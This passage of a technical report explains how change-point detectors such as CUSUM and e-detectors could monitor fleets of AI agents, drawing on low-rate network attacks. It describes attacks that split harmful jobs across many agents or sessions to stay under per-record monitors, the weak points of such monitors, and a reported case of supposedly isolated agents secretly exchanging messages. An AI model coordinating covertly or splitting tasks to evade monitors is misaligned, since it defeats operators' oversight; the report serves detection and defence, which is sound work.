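# Detecting coordinated low-rate activity: what change-point and anomaly-detection theory offers for monitoring AI agents

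## What is a low-rate distributed attack, and what would one look like among AI agents?

In a low-rate distributed attack, many sources attack a computer system, but each does too little to stand out. A computer that tries ten thousand passwords in an hour is easy to spot, but if those attempts are spread across ten thousand computers, each one looks like a person who mistyped, and defenders can find the attack only by combining the records. Network defenders have dealt with such attacks since at least the early 2000s, and many of their tools come from two fields of statistics. Anomaly detection is the search for measurements that do not fit a description of normal behaviour, and change-point detection is the search for the moment when a series of measurements starts to behave differently.

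Operators of AI agents now have a similar problem. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by itself, running commands, searching the web and calling other software. Companies run thousands of agents and commonly check them one at a time, with a monitor that scores each agent's record for signs of harm. Someone who splits a harmful task across many agents can keep each record looking harmless.

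### Why a threshold catches a flood

The simplest attack on a network is the flood, in which an attacker sends a server more traffic than it can handle, usually from many hijacked machines at once, so that real users can't get through. Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites from floods, blocked 18.2 million of them at the network level between July and September 2026. About 98% stayed under 1 gigabit per second and 96% ended within ten minutes, while 251 exceeded 1 terabit per second. A flood under 1 gigabit per second can still overwhelm its target. In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) put the traffic needed to overwhelm a server or website at 100 megabits per second (Mb/s).

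Suppose a website normally receives about 20 Mb/s and rarely more than 40. An alarm set at 60 stays silent on ordinary days and goes off within seconds of a 100 Mb/s flood. The alarm works because it measures volume, which is how the flood does its damage. In *Low-Rate TCP-Targeted Denial of Service Attacks*, Kuzmanovic and Knightly (2003) called flooding a "sledge-hammer" approach whose high rate gives defenders a statistical anomaly to detect and a trail to the attacker. They then described an attack that relies on timing instead of high volume.

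### Short pulses: the shrew attack

Kuzmanovic and Knightly named their attack after the shrew, a small animal that kills much larger ones. The attack targets TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. A TCP sender that loses a packet or two slows down a little and recovers within a fraction of a second, but one that loses many packets at once stops, waits for a set time called the retransmission timeout, and tries again with a single packet. The recommended minimum wait is one second, because shorter waits make senders resend packets that were only late and leave congestion too little time to clear.

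The attack exploits that shared, predictable second. A burst of traffic lasting perhaps a tenth of a second fills the queue at the busiest link on the route, so the connections passing through it lose packets and wait a second before trying again. The attacker sends nothing during that wait, then sends another burst when they retry. In the paper's simplified model, with a one-second timeout and a burst every *T* seconds (*T* at least 1), the victims keep a fraction (*T* − 1)/*T* of their normal throughput. They keep half when bursts come every two seconds and none when they come every second. More traffic does not always do more harm. In the same model, sending a burst every 0.75 seconds takes a third more traffic than sending one every second, but leaves the victims a third of their normal throughput.

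The two researchers also tried the attack on real networks, on a deliberately small scale. A machine in Lausanne sent 100-millisecond bursts of 10 Mb/s at a file transfer in Zurich every 1.1 seconds, an average of only 0.909 Mb/s. The transfer rate fell from 9.8 Mb/s to 1.2 Mb/s, so the victim lost more than nine bits of throughput for each bit the attacker sent.

Kuzmanovic and Knightly simulated a router scheme that identifies heavy senders by the packets they lose, on a 1.5 Mb/s link. It detected the pulses only once they peaked at 4 Mb/s in one test, or lasted 300 milliseconds in another, although much gentler pulses were already harmful. A shorter measuring interval would have caught them, but also many legitimate connections that send in bursts. Chen and Hwang (2006), in *Collaborative detection and filtering of shrew DDoS attacks using spectral analysis*, noted that average bandwidth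 differs very little with and without a shrew attack. They instead examined the frequency spectrum of the traffic, where a regular pulse is visible.

### Many senders who each do little

The other way to stay under a threshold is to divide the work among many sources. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes an attack on SSH, a service for logging in to a computer remotely. Administrators often run scripts that ban any address after a few failed logins. One system received 216 login attempts in 32 hours from 138 addresses, an average of fewer than two per address, which was too few to trigger a ban. The combined rate was also low, peaking at 20 attempts an hour.

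The order of the attempts gave the attack away. The usernames ran in sequence from "aaa", and the addresses took turns almost perfectly. A university then sent in logs covering 30 hours, with 600 attempts from 184 addresses, 98 of which also appeared in the original site's logs. The same username tended to arrive at both sites at the same time from different addresses, which suggests that someone was assigning the work centrally. Neither site could have found this pattern in its own logs alone, and even a complete count of attempts would not have shown it.

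Attackers can spread a pulsed attack across many sources. In Chen and Hwang's simulations, a lone attacker's bursts ran at 0.5 megabytes per second or more, while the sources in a distributed attack could each send bursts as low as 0.1 megabytes per second. *Accurately Identifying New QoS Violation* (Kang, Yang and Zhang, 2015) described a trend towards attacks that were both low-rate and highly distributed.

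### Three counterparts among AI agents

The closest parallel to the SSH attack is one operator who spreads a job over many accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built such an attack to test monitors. One model holds the whole plan and passes narrow subtasks, worded as ordinary engineering work, to agents running under separate accounts. The planning model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises by itself, but solved between 36.7% and 40% when it directed stronger agents that lacked the full context. The monitor was a language model that gives each record a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It caught nearly every attack contained in one record while flagging 5% of harmless sessions, but it caught the distributed attack only 20% of the time at modest false-alarm rates.

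People already do this outside the laboratory. Brown and colleagues describe a case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets by splitting the operation into "small, seemingly innocent" tasks, and Anthropic found them by combining evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports similar campaigns to copy a model's abilities, in which each prompt "may seem benign on its own".

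A company monitoring such accounts has the text of the requests, plus records of timing, network addresses and payment methods. The text alone may be of little use. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) includes sample session records in which a session from a copying campaign has a safety score of 0.002, compared with 0.001 for an ordinary user and 0.478 for an openly harmful session. The copying session differs more from the ordinary user's in timing, with requests about 4 seconds apart compared with about 23. These are single records, so they illustrate the kind of difference a monitor might use but don't show how reliable it is.

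A single user can also spread a harmful job over time, in requests that each look harmless. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compare this with "low-and-slow" network intrusions, in which attackers move small amounts of data over long periods. They divided two harmful projects, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon, into parts and gave the parts to nine models in a single prompt, in successive turns of one conversation, or in separate sessions with no shared history. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% for single prompts, 26% for successive turns and 37.4% for separate sessions. An attempt counted as a success if the reassembled pieces met half of a checklist, which is a fairly low bar. At least two of the models were hardly more vulnerable when the parts were spread out. For the others, separate sessions helped because the attacker kept every piece but the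 model had no record of the earlier ones.

The useful records here are the model's outputs and the results of its tool calls (the commands, searches and other actions it carries out through software). Isak and Dressman trust these more than the wording of the requests, because a user who wants a phishing kit can easily present the request as a class project but still has to obtain the login page, the email and the kit's other parts.

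The remaining type has no human attacker. Agents given separate tasks may begin to cooperate without being asked. In July 2026, for example, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through a shared software store, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The richest evidence in such a case is the agents' messages and the reasoning they write out as they work, though network alerts and service outages can also provide hints. Contact between agents proves little by itself, because some agents are meant to communicate. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that the company trains its models to do so through an official collaboration tool. A monitor has to find coordination, meaning dependence between agents' actions that serves a common end. Agents that act alike because they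 have similar tasks or run on the same model are not coordinating.

### The basic terms, and an example fleet

The example fleet in this report has 10,000 AI agents, and a monitor gives each agent one suspicion score an hour. That size is realistic, since the evaluation that METR investigated launched tens of thousands of agents. When an agent behaves normally, its scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

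A *stream* is the sequence of scores from one agent, and its *baseline* is the statistical description of those scores when nothing is wrong (here, mean 0 and standard deviation 1). *Background traffic* is the legitimate activity in which an attack hides, and a *false alarm* is an alarm not caused by an attack. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever an agent scores above 3, each agent sets off a false alarm only about once in 740 hours, but the example fleet produces 13 or 14 every hour. Raising the threshold to 5 reduces the fleet's false alarms to about one in two weeks. False alarms also add up in real monitors. The activation monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), which reads a model's internal signals, flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but at that rate 10,000 harmless sessions would produce 56 flags.

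Now suppose 1,000 of the agents start working on a shared harmful job at noon, and their average score rises from 0 to 0.5. Noon is the *change point*, the moment when the distribution of the measurements changes. The time from then until the alarm is the *detection delay*. With a threshold of 5 on each agent, the delay averages about a week, and there is a 43% chance that the alarm flags an agent that had no part in the job.

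An *aggregate*, one number computed over many streams, does far better. One such aggregate is the sum of all 10,000 scores each hour. If the streams are independent, this total has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100 (the square root of 10,000) without an attack. The attack adds 500, or five standard deviations, in the first hour. The table shows results for three thresholds on the total. Its second column gives the *average run length*, the mean time until an alarm, when there is no attack. A delay of one hour means that the first total after the attack began raised the alarm.

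| Alarm when the hourly total exceeds | Average run length with no attack | Mean delay, 1,000 agents scoring 0.5 higher | Mean delay, 1,000 agents scoring 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 44 hours | 1.0 hour | 6.3 hours |
| 300 | 31 days | 1.0 hour | 44 hours |
| 400 | 3.6 years | 1.2 hours | 31 days |

The last column shows the hard case, in which the 1,000 agents each score only 0.1 higher. The total then rises by just one standard deviation, and the operator has to choose between a false alarm every other day and a delay of a month. This tradeoff is so poor partly because the operator judges each hour separately and ignores the evidence from earlier hours.

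An alarm on the total also doesn't show who took part. Identifying the participants is called *attribution* and needs further evidence. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) separates detection from attribution. The method first measures how far the totals in each time interval depart from normal, without access to account names, and then checks which accounts recur in the abnormal intervals. Its premise is that an unusual total does not by itself establish coordination.

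### What has to hold for AI agents

The figures for the example fleet depend on five assumptions, which real agents may or may not satisfy.

1. The operator knows the baseline. In the example it is given. In practice the operator has to estimate it from past behaviour, and a new model or a new batch of tasks can move every agent's score on a day when nothing is wrong.

2. The streams are independent. Small departures matter a great deal here. If every pair of agents has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total rises from 100 to about 1,005, and an attack that adds 500 disappears into the noise. Innocent users do move together: *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) gives the examples of a homework deadline that sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and of company scripts that send near-identical prompts from several accounts.

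3. The attack has an effect on the quantity that the operator measures. The shrew attack barely moved average bandwidth, and a suspicion score that reads only content may barely move when someone copies a model through ordinary-looking questions.

4. There is enough time before the harm is done. Cloudflare has recorded very large floods that were over in 35 seconds, too fast for any human response. The distributed attack that Brown and colleagues built could carry out essentially a whole break-in before a standard monitor caught it, so a delay of an hour or two might already be too long.

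5. The opponent does not adapt. The people behind the SSH attack evidently knew roughly where the banning scripts drew the line and stayed below it. Isak and Dressman assume a user who keeps to one user ID, and leave for future work the attacker who opens a second account.

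## How does a change-point detector add up evidence too weak to notice at any one moment?

An agent whose average suspicion score rises from 0 to 1 still looks ordinary in any single hour, since a normal agent scores above 1 about one hour in six. The change is clear over a day, because the average of 24 hourly scores usually falls within 0.4 of the underlying average, whether that is 0 or 1. An operator who knew when the change happened could average the scores since then. Otherwise, the operator needs a rule that adds up recent evidence and drops earlier evidence.

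The standard rule is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Change-point detection grew out of quality control in factories, according to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work. Lorden proved the first result on how well Page's rule performs.

### From one score to a running sum

CUSUM starts from two descriptions of the stream: the baseline, with probability density *f*₀, and the distribution under attack, with density *f*₁. Each new score *x* gets a weight, the log-likelihood ratio:

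*Z* = ln( *f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*) )

A score that is twice as likely under attack as under normal conditions has a weight of ln 2, or 0.69, and one that is half as likely has a weight of −0.69. Because the weights are logarithms, the operator can add them for independent scores instead of multiplying likelihood ratios. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the attack raises the mean from 0 to *δ*, the weight of a score *x* is *Z* = *δx* − *δ*²/2. This weight is positive, and so counts as evidence of an attack, only when the score exceeds half the expected rise. For a rise of 1, the weight is *x* − 0.5.

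The average weight is negative before the change and positive after it. In the bell-curve case, the two averages are −*δ*²/2 and +*δ*²/2. The signs are the same for any two different distributions, because the distribution that produced a score explains it better, on average, than the other does. The average weight after the change is the *information per observation*, *I*, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the bell-curve case, *I* is 0.5 for a rise of one standard deviation and 0.005 for a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation.

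If the operator suspected that the change came right after hour *k*, the evidence for that would be the sum of all the weights since hour *k*. Since *k* is unknown, CUSUM uses the largest such sum over all possible starting points. This sounds like a lot of work but needs only one stored number per stream. The best sum ending now either extends the best sum ending an hour ago or, if that would leave it below zero, starts afresh:

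*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *Z*ₙ), with *S*₀ = 0

The detector raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. While nothing is wrong, the downward drift keeps pushing the sum back to zero, so an agent's quiet month does not offset evidence of a later attack. After the change, the sum climbs by *I* per hour on average.

### Eleven hours by hand

The table shows eleven made-up scores for one agent. The change comes after hour 5, the expected rise is 1, and the alarm threshold is 3.

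| Hour | Score *x* | Weight *x* − 0.5 | Running sum *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 11 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.1 (alarm) |

In hour 3 a fairly high score raises the sum a little, but the next score cancels the increase. From hour 6 the gains outweigh the losses, and the alarm comes six hours after the change. No score in the table is remarkable. The highest is 1.9, which a normal agent exceeds about once in 35 hours, and the score that triggers the alarm is only 0.8. The detector estimates that the change happened at hour 5, the last hour in which the sum was zero. This estimate is exactly right here, but in general it is only a rough guide.

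A threshold of 3 is too low for real use. With no attack under way, this detector would raise a false alarm about every 118 hours. (This figure and the tuned CUSUM delays below come from a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund.)

### How long detection takes

The threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay. To compare detectors fairly, Lorden's *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) requires each to have an average run length of at least *γ* when there is no attack. It then judges them by their worst-case delay, which is the longest delay for any change time and any earlier observations. For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the sum at zero when the change comes, because the sum can't go any lower.

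Lorden proved that as *γ* grows, the smallest worst-case delay that any detector can achieve approaches

delay ≈ ln *γ* / *I*

and that CUSUM with a threshold of ln *γ* achieves it. The second half is easy to see, since a sum that climbs by *I* per hour needs about ln *γ* / *I* hours to reach ln *γ*.

CUSUM's false-alarm guarantee follows from a series of tests, with a new one starting every hour. Each test adds up weights from its own starting time and never resets. If nothing is wrong, a given test has at most a 1/*γ* chance of ever reaching ln *γ*. Lorden showed that the first alarm from the whole series then takes at least *γ* hours on average. CUSUM raises its first alarm at the same time as this series would, but it tracks only one number.

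Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986) showed in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that *γ* does not have to be large. For any *γ*, if the operator sets CUSUM's threshold so that its average run length is exactly *γ*, no detector with an average run length of at least *γ* has a smaller worst-case delay.

Suppose the operator of one agent accepts a false alarm every 10,000 hours, or about once in 14 months. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the formula gives 9.2/0.5, or about 18 hours, to detect a rise of 1 in the agent's mean score. For a rise of 0.1, it gives 9.2/0.005, or about 1,840 hours, which is eleven weeks. Over *n* hours, the attack adds *nδ* to the total score, while chance fluctuations grow only as the square root of *n*. The signal stands out once *δ*√*n* is large enough, so a signal ten times weaker takes a hundred times longer to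 find.

The formula is a guide for when false alarms are rare, and it is pessimistic for weak signals. The table compares it with a CUSUM tuned to a run length of exactly 10,000 hours and with an alarm on single scores that has the same run length.

| Rise in mean score | Information per hour | Delay by the formula | Delay, tuned CUSUM | Delay, alarm on single scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 18 hours | 15 hours | 305 hours |
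| 0.5 | 0.125 | 74 hours | 49 hours | 1,560 hours |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,840 hours | 600 hours | 6,800 hours |

The gap in the last row arises because a threshold of ln *γ* is guaranteed to be high enough but can be higher than necessary. When the expected rise is small, the sum moves in tiny steps and rarely gets far by chance. With a threshold of 9.2, a detector built for a rise of 0.1 would raise a false alarm only about once in two million hours, so the operator can lower the threshold considerably. A signal one-tenth as strong then takes about forty times as long to detect, and this ratio approaches one hundred as the operator demands rarer false alarms. A simulation in *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows a similar gap for a coin whose chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.6, with a run length of 500 tosses. The formula gives a delay of 309 tosses, but a CUSUM with a tuned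 threshold had a worst average delay of 91.

Because the delay in the formula grows with the logarithm of the run length, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3/*I* to the delay, or less than five hours for a rise of 1. Operators of many agents need each detector to raise few false alarms, because they add up across a fleet. According to the formula, raising each detector's run length from 10,000 hours to 100 million doubles the delay, from 18 hours to 37.

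CUSUM also detects the attack faster in the hard case of the example fleet, since the hourly total is itself a single stream with a rise of 1. When both methods are set to give one false alarm every 31 days, CUSUM on the total takes about 10 hours to detect the attack, compared with 44 hours for the plain threshold. When they are set to give one every 3.6 years, CUSUM takes about 17 hours, compared with 31 days for the plain threshold.

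### What the proofs assume

The classical results assume independent observations, known distributions before and after the change, and a change that is sudden and lasting. Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, keeps these assumptions but uses a milder measure of delay, which averages over the histories that have produced no alarm so far and takes the worst case only over the time of the change. CUSUM is not exactly optimal on that measure. Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a comparison with its main alternative, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios from all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. CUSUM was faster at detecting early changes, but Shiryaev–Roberts was faster for late ones.

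The independence assumption matters because an agent's scores in neighbouring hours are probably correlated. A hard task, for example, may raise them for an afternoon. If the correlation between one hour and the next is 0.3 and fades from there, a CUSUM designed to detect a rise of 1 with one false alarm per 10,000 hours will instead raise one every few hundred hours. The theory can handle dependence if the operator knows its form. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a survey of the statistician T. L. Lai's work, describes his 1998 proof that, under some regularity conditions, CUSUM remains optimal for large *γ* when each weight uses the distribution of the new score given all the earlier ones. The operator still has to specify those conditional distributions, and a later section considers whether this is possible for AI agents.

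The assumption that the change lasts is also doubtful for an attack. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) points out that the classical criteria may be unsuitable for a temporary change if an alarm after it ends is of little use. An agent whose score rises by 1 for only six hours will usually have finished before the tuned detector, which has an average delay of 15 hours, raises an alarm. For such attacks, the chance of detection before the attack ends is a better measure than the average delay.

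### When the size of the rise is unknown

Operators usually know far more about normal behaviour than about future attacks. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (Tartakovsky and Spivak, 2023) lists three conventional ways to handle this: pick a representative attack and tune the detector to it, average over many possible attacks, or estimate the attack from the data as they arrive.

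The simplest approach is to tune the detector for one guessed size of rise, but a wrong guess can greatly delay detection. A CUSUM tuned for a rise of 1 subtracts 0.5 from every score. If the real rise is only 0.1, the sum still drifts downward after the change, and the alarm sounds only when random variation outweighs the drift. With the threshold set for one false alarm per 10,000 hours, that takes about 2,800 hours, compared with 600 for a detector tuned to the right size. The opposite mistake adds less delay. A detector tuned for 0.1 needs about 42 hours to find a rise of 1, compared with 15 for the right tuning. An operator who is unsure of the size, and can tolerate an extra day's delay in detecting a strong attack, should therefore tune for a weak one.

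Lorden's 1971 paper also covers the third approach for a broad family of distributions. At every step, the detector tries every possible size and starting point of the change and keeps the combination that fits best. For large *γ*, this achieves the ln *γ* / *I* delay whatever the true size is. However, the recursion no longer works, and the computation per step grows with the length of the record. Limiting the search to a recent window reduces the computation, but the best window length depends on the unknown size of the change.

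### The non-parametric CUSUM

All these methods require knowing the shape of the baseline distribution. Scores between 0 and 1, like those from the monitor Brown and colleagues tested, can't follow an exact bell curve, and their actual distribution may be hard to describe. The *non-parametric CUSUM* doesn't require knowing the distribution's shape. The operator subtracts the normal mean and a further allowance from the raw measurement, then uses the result in Page's recursion in place of the log-likelihood ratio.

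Wang, Zhang and Shin (2004), in *Change-Point Monitoring for the Detection of DoS Attacks*, built such a detector for floods of connection requests. Every ten seconds it counts the requests that have no matching reply and divides by the usual number of replies. Call the result *X*. Its normal mean *c* is close to zero, because nearly every genuine request gets a reply. The detector then computes

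*y*ₙ = max(0, *y*ₙ₋₁ + *X*ₙ − *a*)

where *a* is a constant somewhat larger than *c*, and raises an alarm when *y* exceeds a threshold *N*. If an attack raises the mean of *X* by *h*, the sum climbs by *h* − (*a* − *c*) per period, and the delay is about *N* divided by that amount. To find attackers inside their own network, Wang and colleagues set *a* to 0.35, assumed that an attack would add at least 0.7, and wanted an alarm after three periods. With *c* taken as zero this fixes the threshold at 3 × (0.7 − 0.35) = 1.05.

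When the data follow a bell curve, the method loses nothing, because the log-likelihood ratio *δx* − *δ*²/2 equals *δ*(*x* − *δ*/2). Subtracting an allowance of half the expected rise therefore gives ordinary CUSUM on a different scale. For other distributions, the method has three drawbacks.

The first is optimality. Wang and colleagues say that it is difficult to discuss whether the detector is optimal without a complete model of the traffic, and that they chose it because it is simple and generally performs excellently. *A Novel Approach to Detection of Intrusions in Computer Networks* (Tartakovsky, Rozovskii and colleagues, 2006) develops a similar detector and states that it is generally not optimal. It explains that any score can replace the log-likelihood ratio if its mean is negative before the attack and positive afterwards. The sum then drifts the right way, but a raw measurement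 may give a lot of weight to values that carry little evidence. If normal agents occasionally produce a huge score for harmless reasons, a plain sum counts it in full, whereas a likelihood ratio discounts it.

The operator also no longer knows the false-alarm rate. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold if the dependence between measurements fades with time and extreme values are rare enough. But the constants in that exponential depend on details of the traffic that nobody has modelled, so Tartakovsky and colleagues advise measuring the false-alarm rate by experiment at different thresholds. This requires a long record known to be free of attacks.

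The third loss is that the detector can miss weak attacks. An attack whose effect stays below the gap between the allowance and the normal mean never gives the sum an upward drift. With Wang and colleagues' setting, an attacker whose unanswered requests stay below about 35% of the normal number of replies can continue indefinitely with little risk. If the effect exactly equals the gap, the sum has no average drift, and the detection delay grows with the square of the threshold, according to Tartakovsky and colleagues. A smaller allowance reveals weaker attacks but also lets ordinary fluctuations build up, so the operator has to raise the threshold. The best allowance is therefore a compromise, and it depends on an attack that has not yet happened.

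### Bounding false alarms with fewer assumptions

Shin and colleagues developed the *e-detector*, which restores a guaranteed false-alarm rate without requiring a full model of the baseline. They explain it with a gambler who bets against the claim that everything is normal.

Every hour the gambler receives one new dollar and bets all the money held so far on the next score. The bet is set up so that the gambler can't expect to gain if the stream is normal. After *n* hours the expected wealth is therefore at most *n* dollars, the total received. Likewise, at any stopping time, meaning one chosen using only the scores seen so far, the expected wealth is at most the expected number of hours played. Shin and colleagues define an e-detector by this inequality, which must hold for every distribution that the operator counts as normal.

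Suppose the alarm goes off once the gambler's wealth is at least 10,000 dollars. The expected wealth at that moment can't exceed the expected number of hours elapsed, so the average run length is guaranteed to be at least 10,000 hours. The operator can therefore set the threshold without a simulation or an attack-free record.

If scores lie between 0 and 1 and their normal mean is at most 0.1, one valid bet multiplies the gambler's money by 0.8 + 2*x* after a score of *x*. A score of 0 loses a fifth of the money, a score of 0.1 leaves it unchanged, and a score of 0.5 multiplies it by 1.8. As long as the mean score is 0.1 or less, the average multiplier is 1 or less, whatever the shape of the distribution. If the gambler starts with nothing and adds a dollar before each bet, scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.5 bring the total to $0.80, then $2.52, then $6.34. The total grows exponentially if scores stay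 steadily above 0.1.

If the multiplier is the likelihood ratio *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*), this scheme becomes the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. With the same multiplier, a variant that tracks only the most successful of the hourly dollars becomes CUSUM, with the logarithm of wealth in place of the running sum. Both classical detectors are therefore special cases of the new method. For these cases, Shin and colleagues give an upper limit on the delay that holds for any run length. For the single agent with a run length of 10,000 hours, the limit is about 23 hours for a rise of 1 and 2,240 hours for a rise of 0.1.

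When the strength of an attack is unknown, the gambler uses a mixture, dividing each dollar among bets of different sizes, some suited to strong attacks and some to weak ones. The total is still a valid e-detector because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. Switching to whichever bet has done best in hindsight would generally break the guarantee.

In the coin simulation, Shin and colleagues set up the mixture using only the assumption that the new chance of heads lay between 0.51 and 0.99. The ordinary CUSUM, which was given the true value and a tuned threshold, had a worst average delay of 91 tosses. The search over all possible sizes, also tuned, had the longest delay, at 124 tosses. The Shiryaev–Roberts version of the e-detector fell between them with the untuned threshold, so the guarantee added little delay here.

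They also applied the method to eight seasons of games played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved sharply after LeBron James returned in 2014. They assumed only that no game ends with a margin above 80 points, and that the team's average margin was −1 or worse before the change and better than +1 after it. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raised an alarm on 10 March 2015, during James's first season back. The CUSUM version, with the same threshold, raised one in February 2016. That threshold is often much higher than CUSUM needs, but lowering it safely requires knowledge of the baseline, which the method was designed to work without. Shin and colleagues therefore recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when the baseline is poorly known.

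The guarantee concerns an average, so early false alarms are still possible. Shin and colleagues describe a stricter version that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but the longer the stream has been running before an attack, the longer this version takes to detect it.

The remaining assumption is weaker than independence but still hard to satisfy. In the betting example, the expected score must be at most 0.1 in every normal hour, *given everything that has happened so far*. The distribution of scores may change from hour to hour, but the condition fails if a normal agent starts a hard task and can then be expected to score 0.15 all afternoon. The operator can restore the condition by raising the limit to 0.15. But an attack that lifts an agent's average from 0.05 to 0.12 would then stay within the limit, and the gambler could not expect to profit from it however long it lasted.

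## How well do these detectors find low-rate floods in network traffic?

In most tests of these detectors, researchers record ordinary traffic on a real network, add an attack they generated, and measure how often and how quickly the detector finds it. The early tests used SYN floods, which exploit the way TCP connections open. To open one, a computer sends a short request called a SYN. The server replies, sets aside some memory and waits for a confirmation, typically for up to 75 seconds. If an attacker sends many SYNs with false return addresses, the confirmations never come, the memory fills up and the server refuses connections from real users.

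### Comparing openings with closings

SYNs arrive in bursts and their number varies with the time of day, so a modest flood can look like normal busy traffic. *Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and Shin, 2002) therefore compares SYNs with FINs, the packets that close a connection. Most connections last between 12 and 19 seconds, so in normal use the number of SYNs in any 20-second period roughly matches the number of FINs in the 20-second period that starts ten seconds later. The paper divides the difference by the usual number of FINs and runs CUSUM on the result.

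Researchers added artificial floods to traffic leaving the University of North Carolina (UNC), whose network served more than 35,000 people. The detector caught every flood of 35 connection requests (SYNs) per second, taking nearly six minutes on average, but only 70% of floods of 33 per second.

Their 2004 version, in *Change-Point Monitoring for Detection of DoS Attacks*, is the non-parametric CUSUM from the previous section. It compares outgoing SYNs with the servers' replies. Most replies arrive within half a second, so their timing varies much less than that of connection closings. An attacker also can't hide the flood by sending FINs along with the SYNs. The table gives results for ten-minute floods added to traffic from UNC and the University of Auckland.

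| Network | Flood, SYNs per second | Share of floods detected | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNC | 35 | 80% | 4.1 minutes |
| UNC | 37 | 100% | 3.1 minutes |
| UNC | 60 | 100% | 41 seconds |
| UNC | 120 | 100% | 10 seconds |
| Auckland | 1.5 | 65% | 4.5 minutes |
| Auckland | 1.75 | 100% | 2.3 minutes |
| Auckland | 3 | 100% | 25 seconds |
| Auckland | 5 | 100% | 10 seconds |

The smallest flood that the detector always caught was about twenty times larger at UNC than at Auckland. The detector used the same settings on both networks. With those settings, a flood has to exceed roughly 35% of the normal rate of replies, and UNC had far more replies. An operator who knows the network can tune the settings to find smaller floods. At UNC, Wang and colleagues lowered the allowance from 0.35 to 0.2 and the alarm threshold from 1.05 to 0.6 without causing a false alarm, and the detector could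 then find a flood of 15 SYNs per second.

The original settings produced no false alarms either, but the attack-free recordings lasted only about four hours in total. A detector that raised a false alarm every two hours on average would still have a 14% chance of raising none in four hours. More reassuringly, the running sum never rose above 0.26, about a quarter of the threshold.

These figures are for a detector near the attackers, where an alarm also identifies the network the flood comes from. A distributed attack is hard to detect there. An unprotected server fails at about 500 SYNs per second, and 20 networks the size of UNC could reach that rate by sending 25 per second each, well below the lowest rate the detector can find with its standard settings. The separate flows merge near the victim, where the detector found a flood of 500 SYNs per second within ten seconds but could not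 identify its origin. A server behind a specialised firewall could withstand up to 22,000 SYNs per second, and Wang and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need more than 600 networks like UNC to overwhelm it undetected.

### Strong and weak floods

In *Application of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Detecting SYN Flooding Attacks* (2004), Siris and Papagalou tested how much a good statistical method matters as floods get weaker. They took two 11-hour recordings from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which averaged about 32 SYNs every ten seconds, and added roughly eight attacks of about ten minutes to each. One detector raised an alarm when the SYN count was at least 50% above its recent average four times in a row. The other applied CUSUM to the difference between the count and its recent average.

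When the attacks added 250% to the normal rate, both detectors found all of them in about 30 seconds, with no false alarms. When the attacks added only 50%, both found all of them, but 32% of the simple detector's alarms were false, compared with less than 9% for CUSUM. CUSUM's delay rose to about 100 seconds. Siris and Papagalou explain the difference by noting that the simple detector records only whether each count crossed the threshold, while CUSUM also tracks how far each count was above or below the expected value.

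The 9% figure depends on how often attacks happen. If each attack set off one alarm, the figure corresponds to about 0.8 false alarms per 11-hour day. On a network with one such attack a month, the same detector would raise about 24 false alarms for every real one. Ahmed, Clark and Mohay also point out in *A Novel Sliding Window Based Change Detection Algorithm for Asymmetric Traffic* (2008) that Siris and Papagalou did not study the effect of varying the attacks' duration and frequency.

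Subtracting a recent average removes the daily rhythm from the counts, but it can also hide a flood that builds slowly. In this experiment, half of the average's weight falls on the last six minutes, so an attacker who built up a flood over several hours would raise the average too, and the difference would stay small.

### Telling a busy hour from an attack

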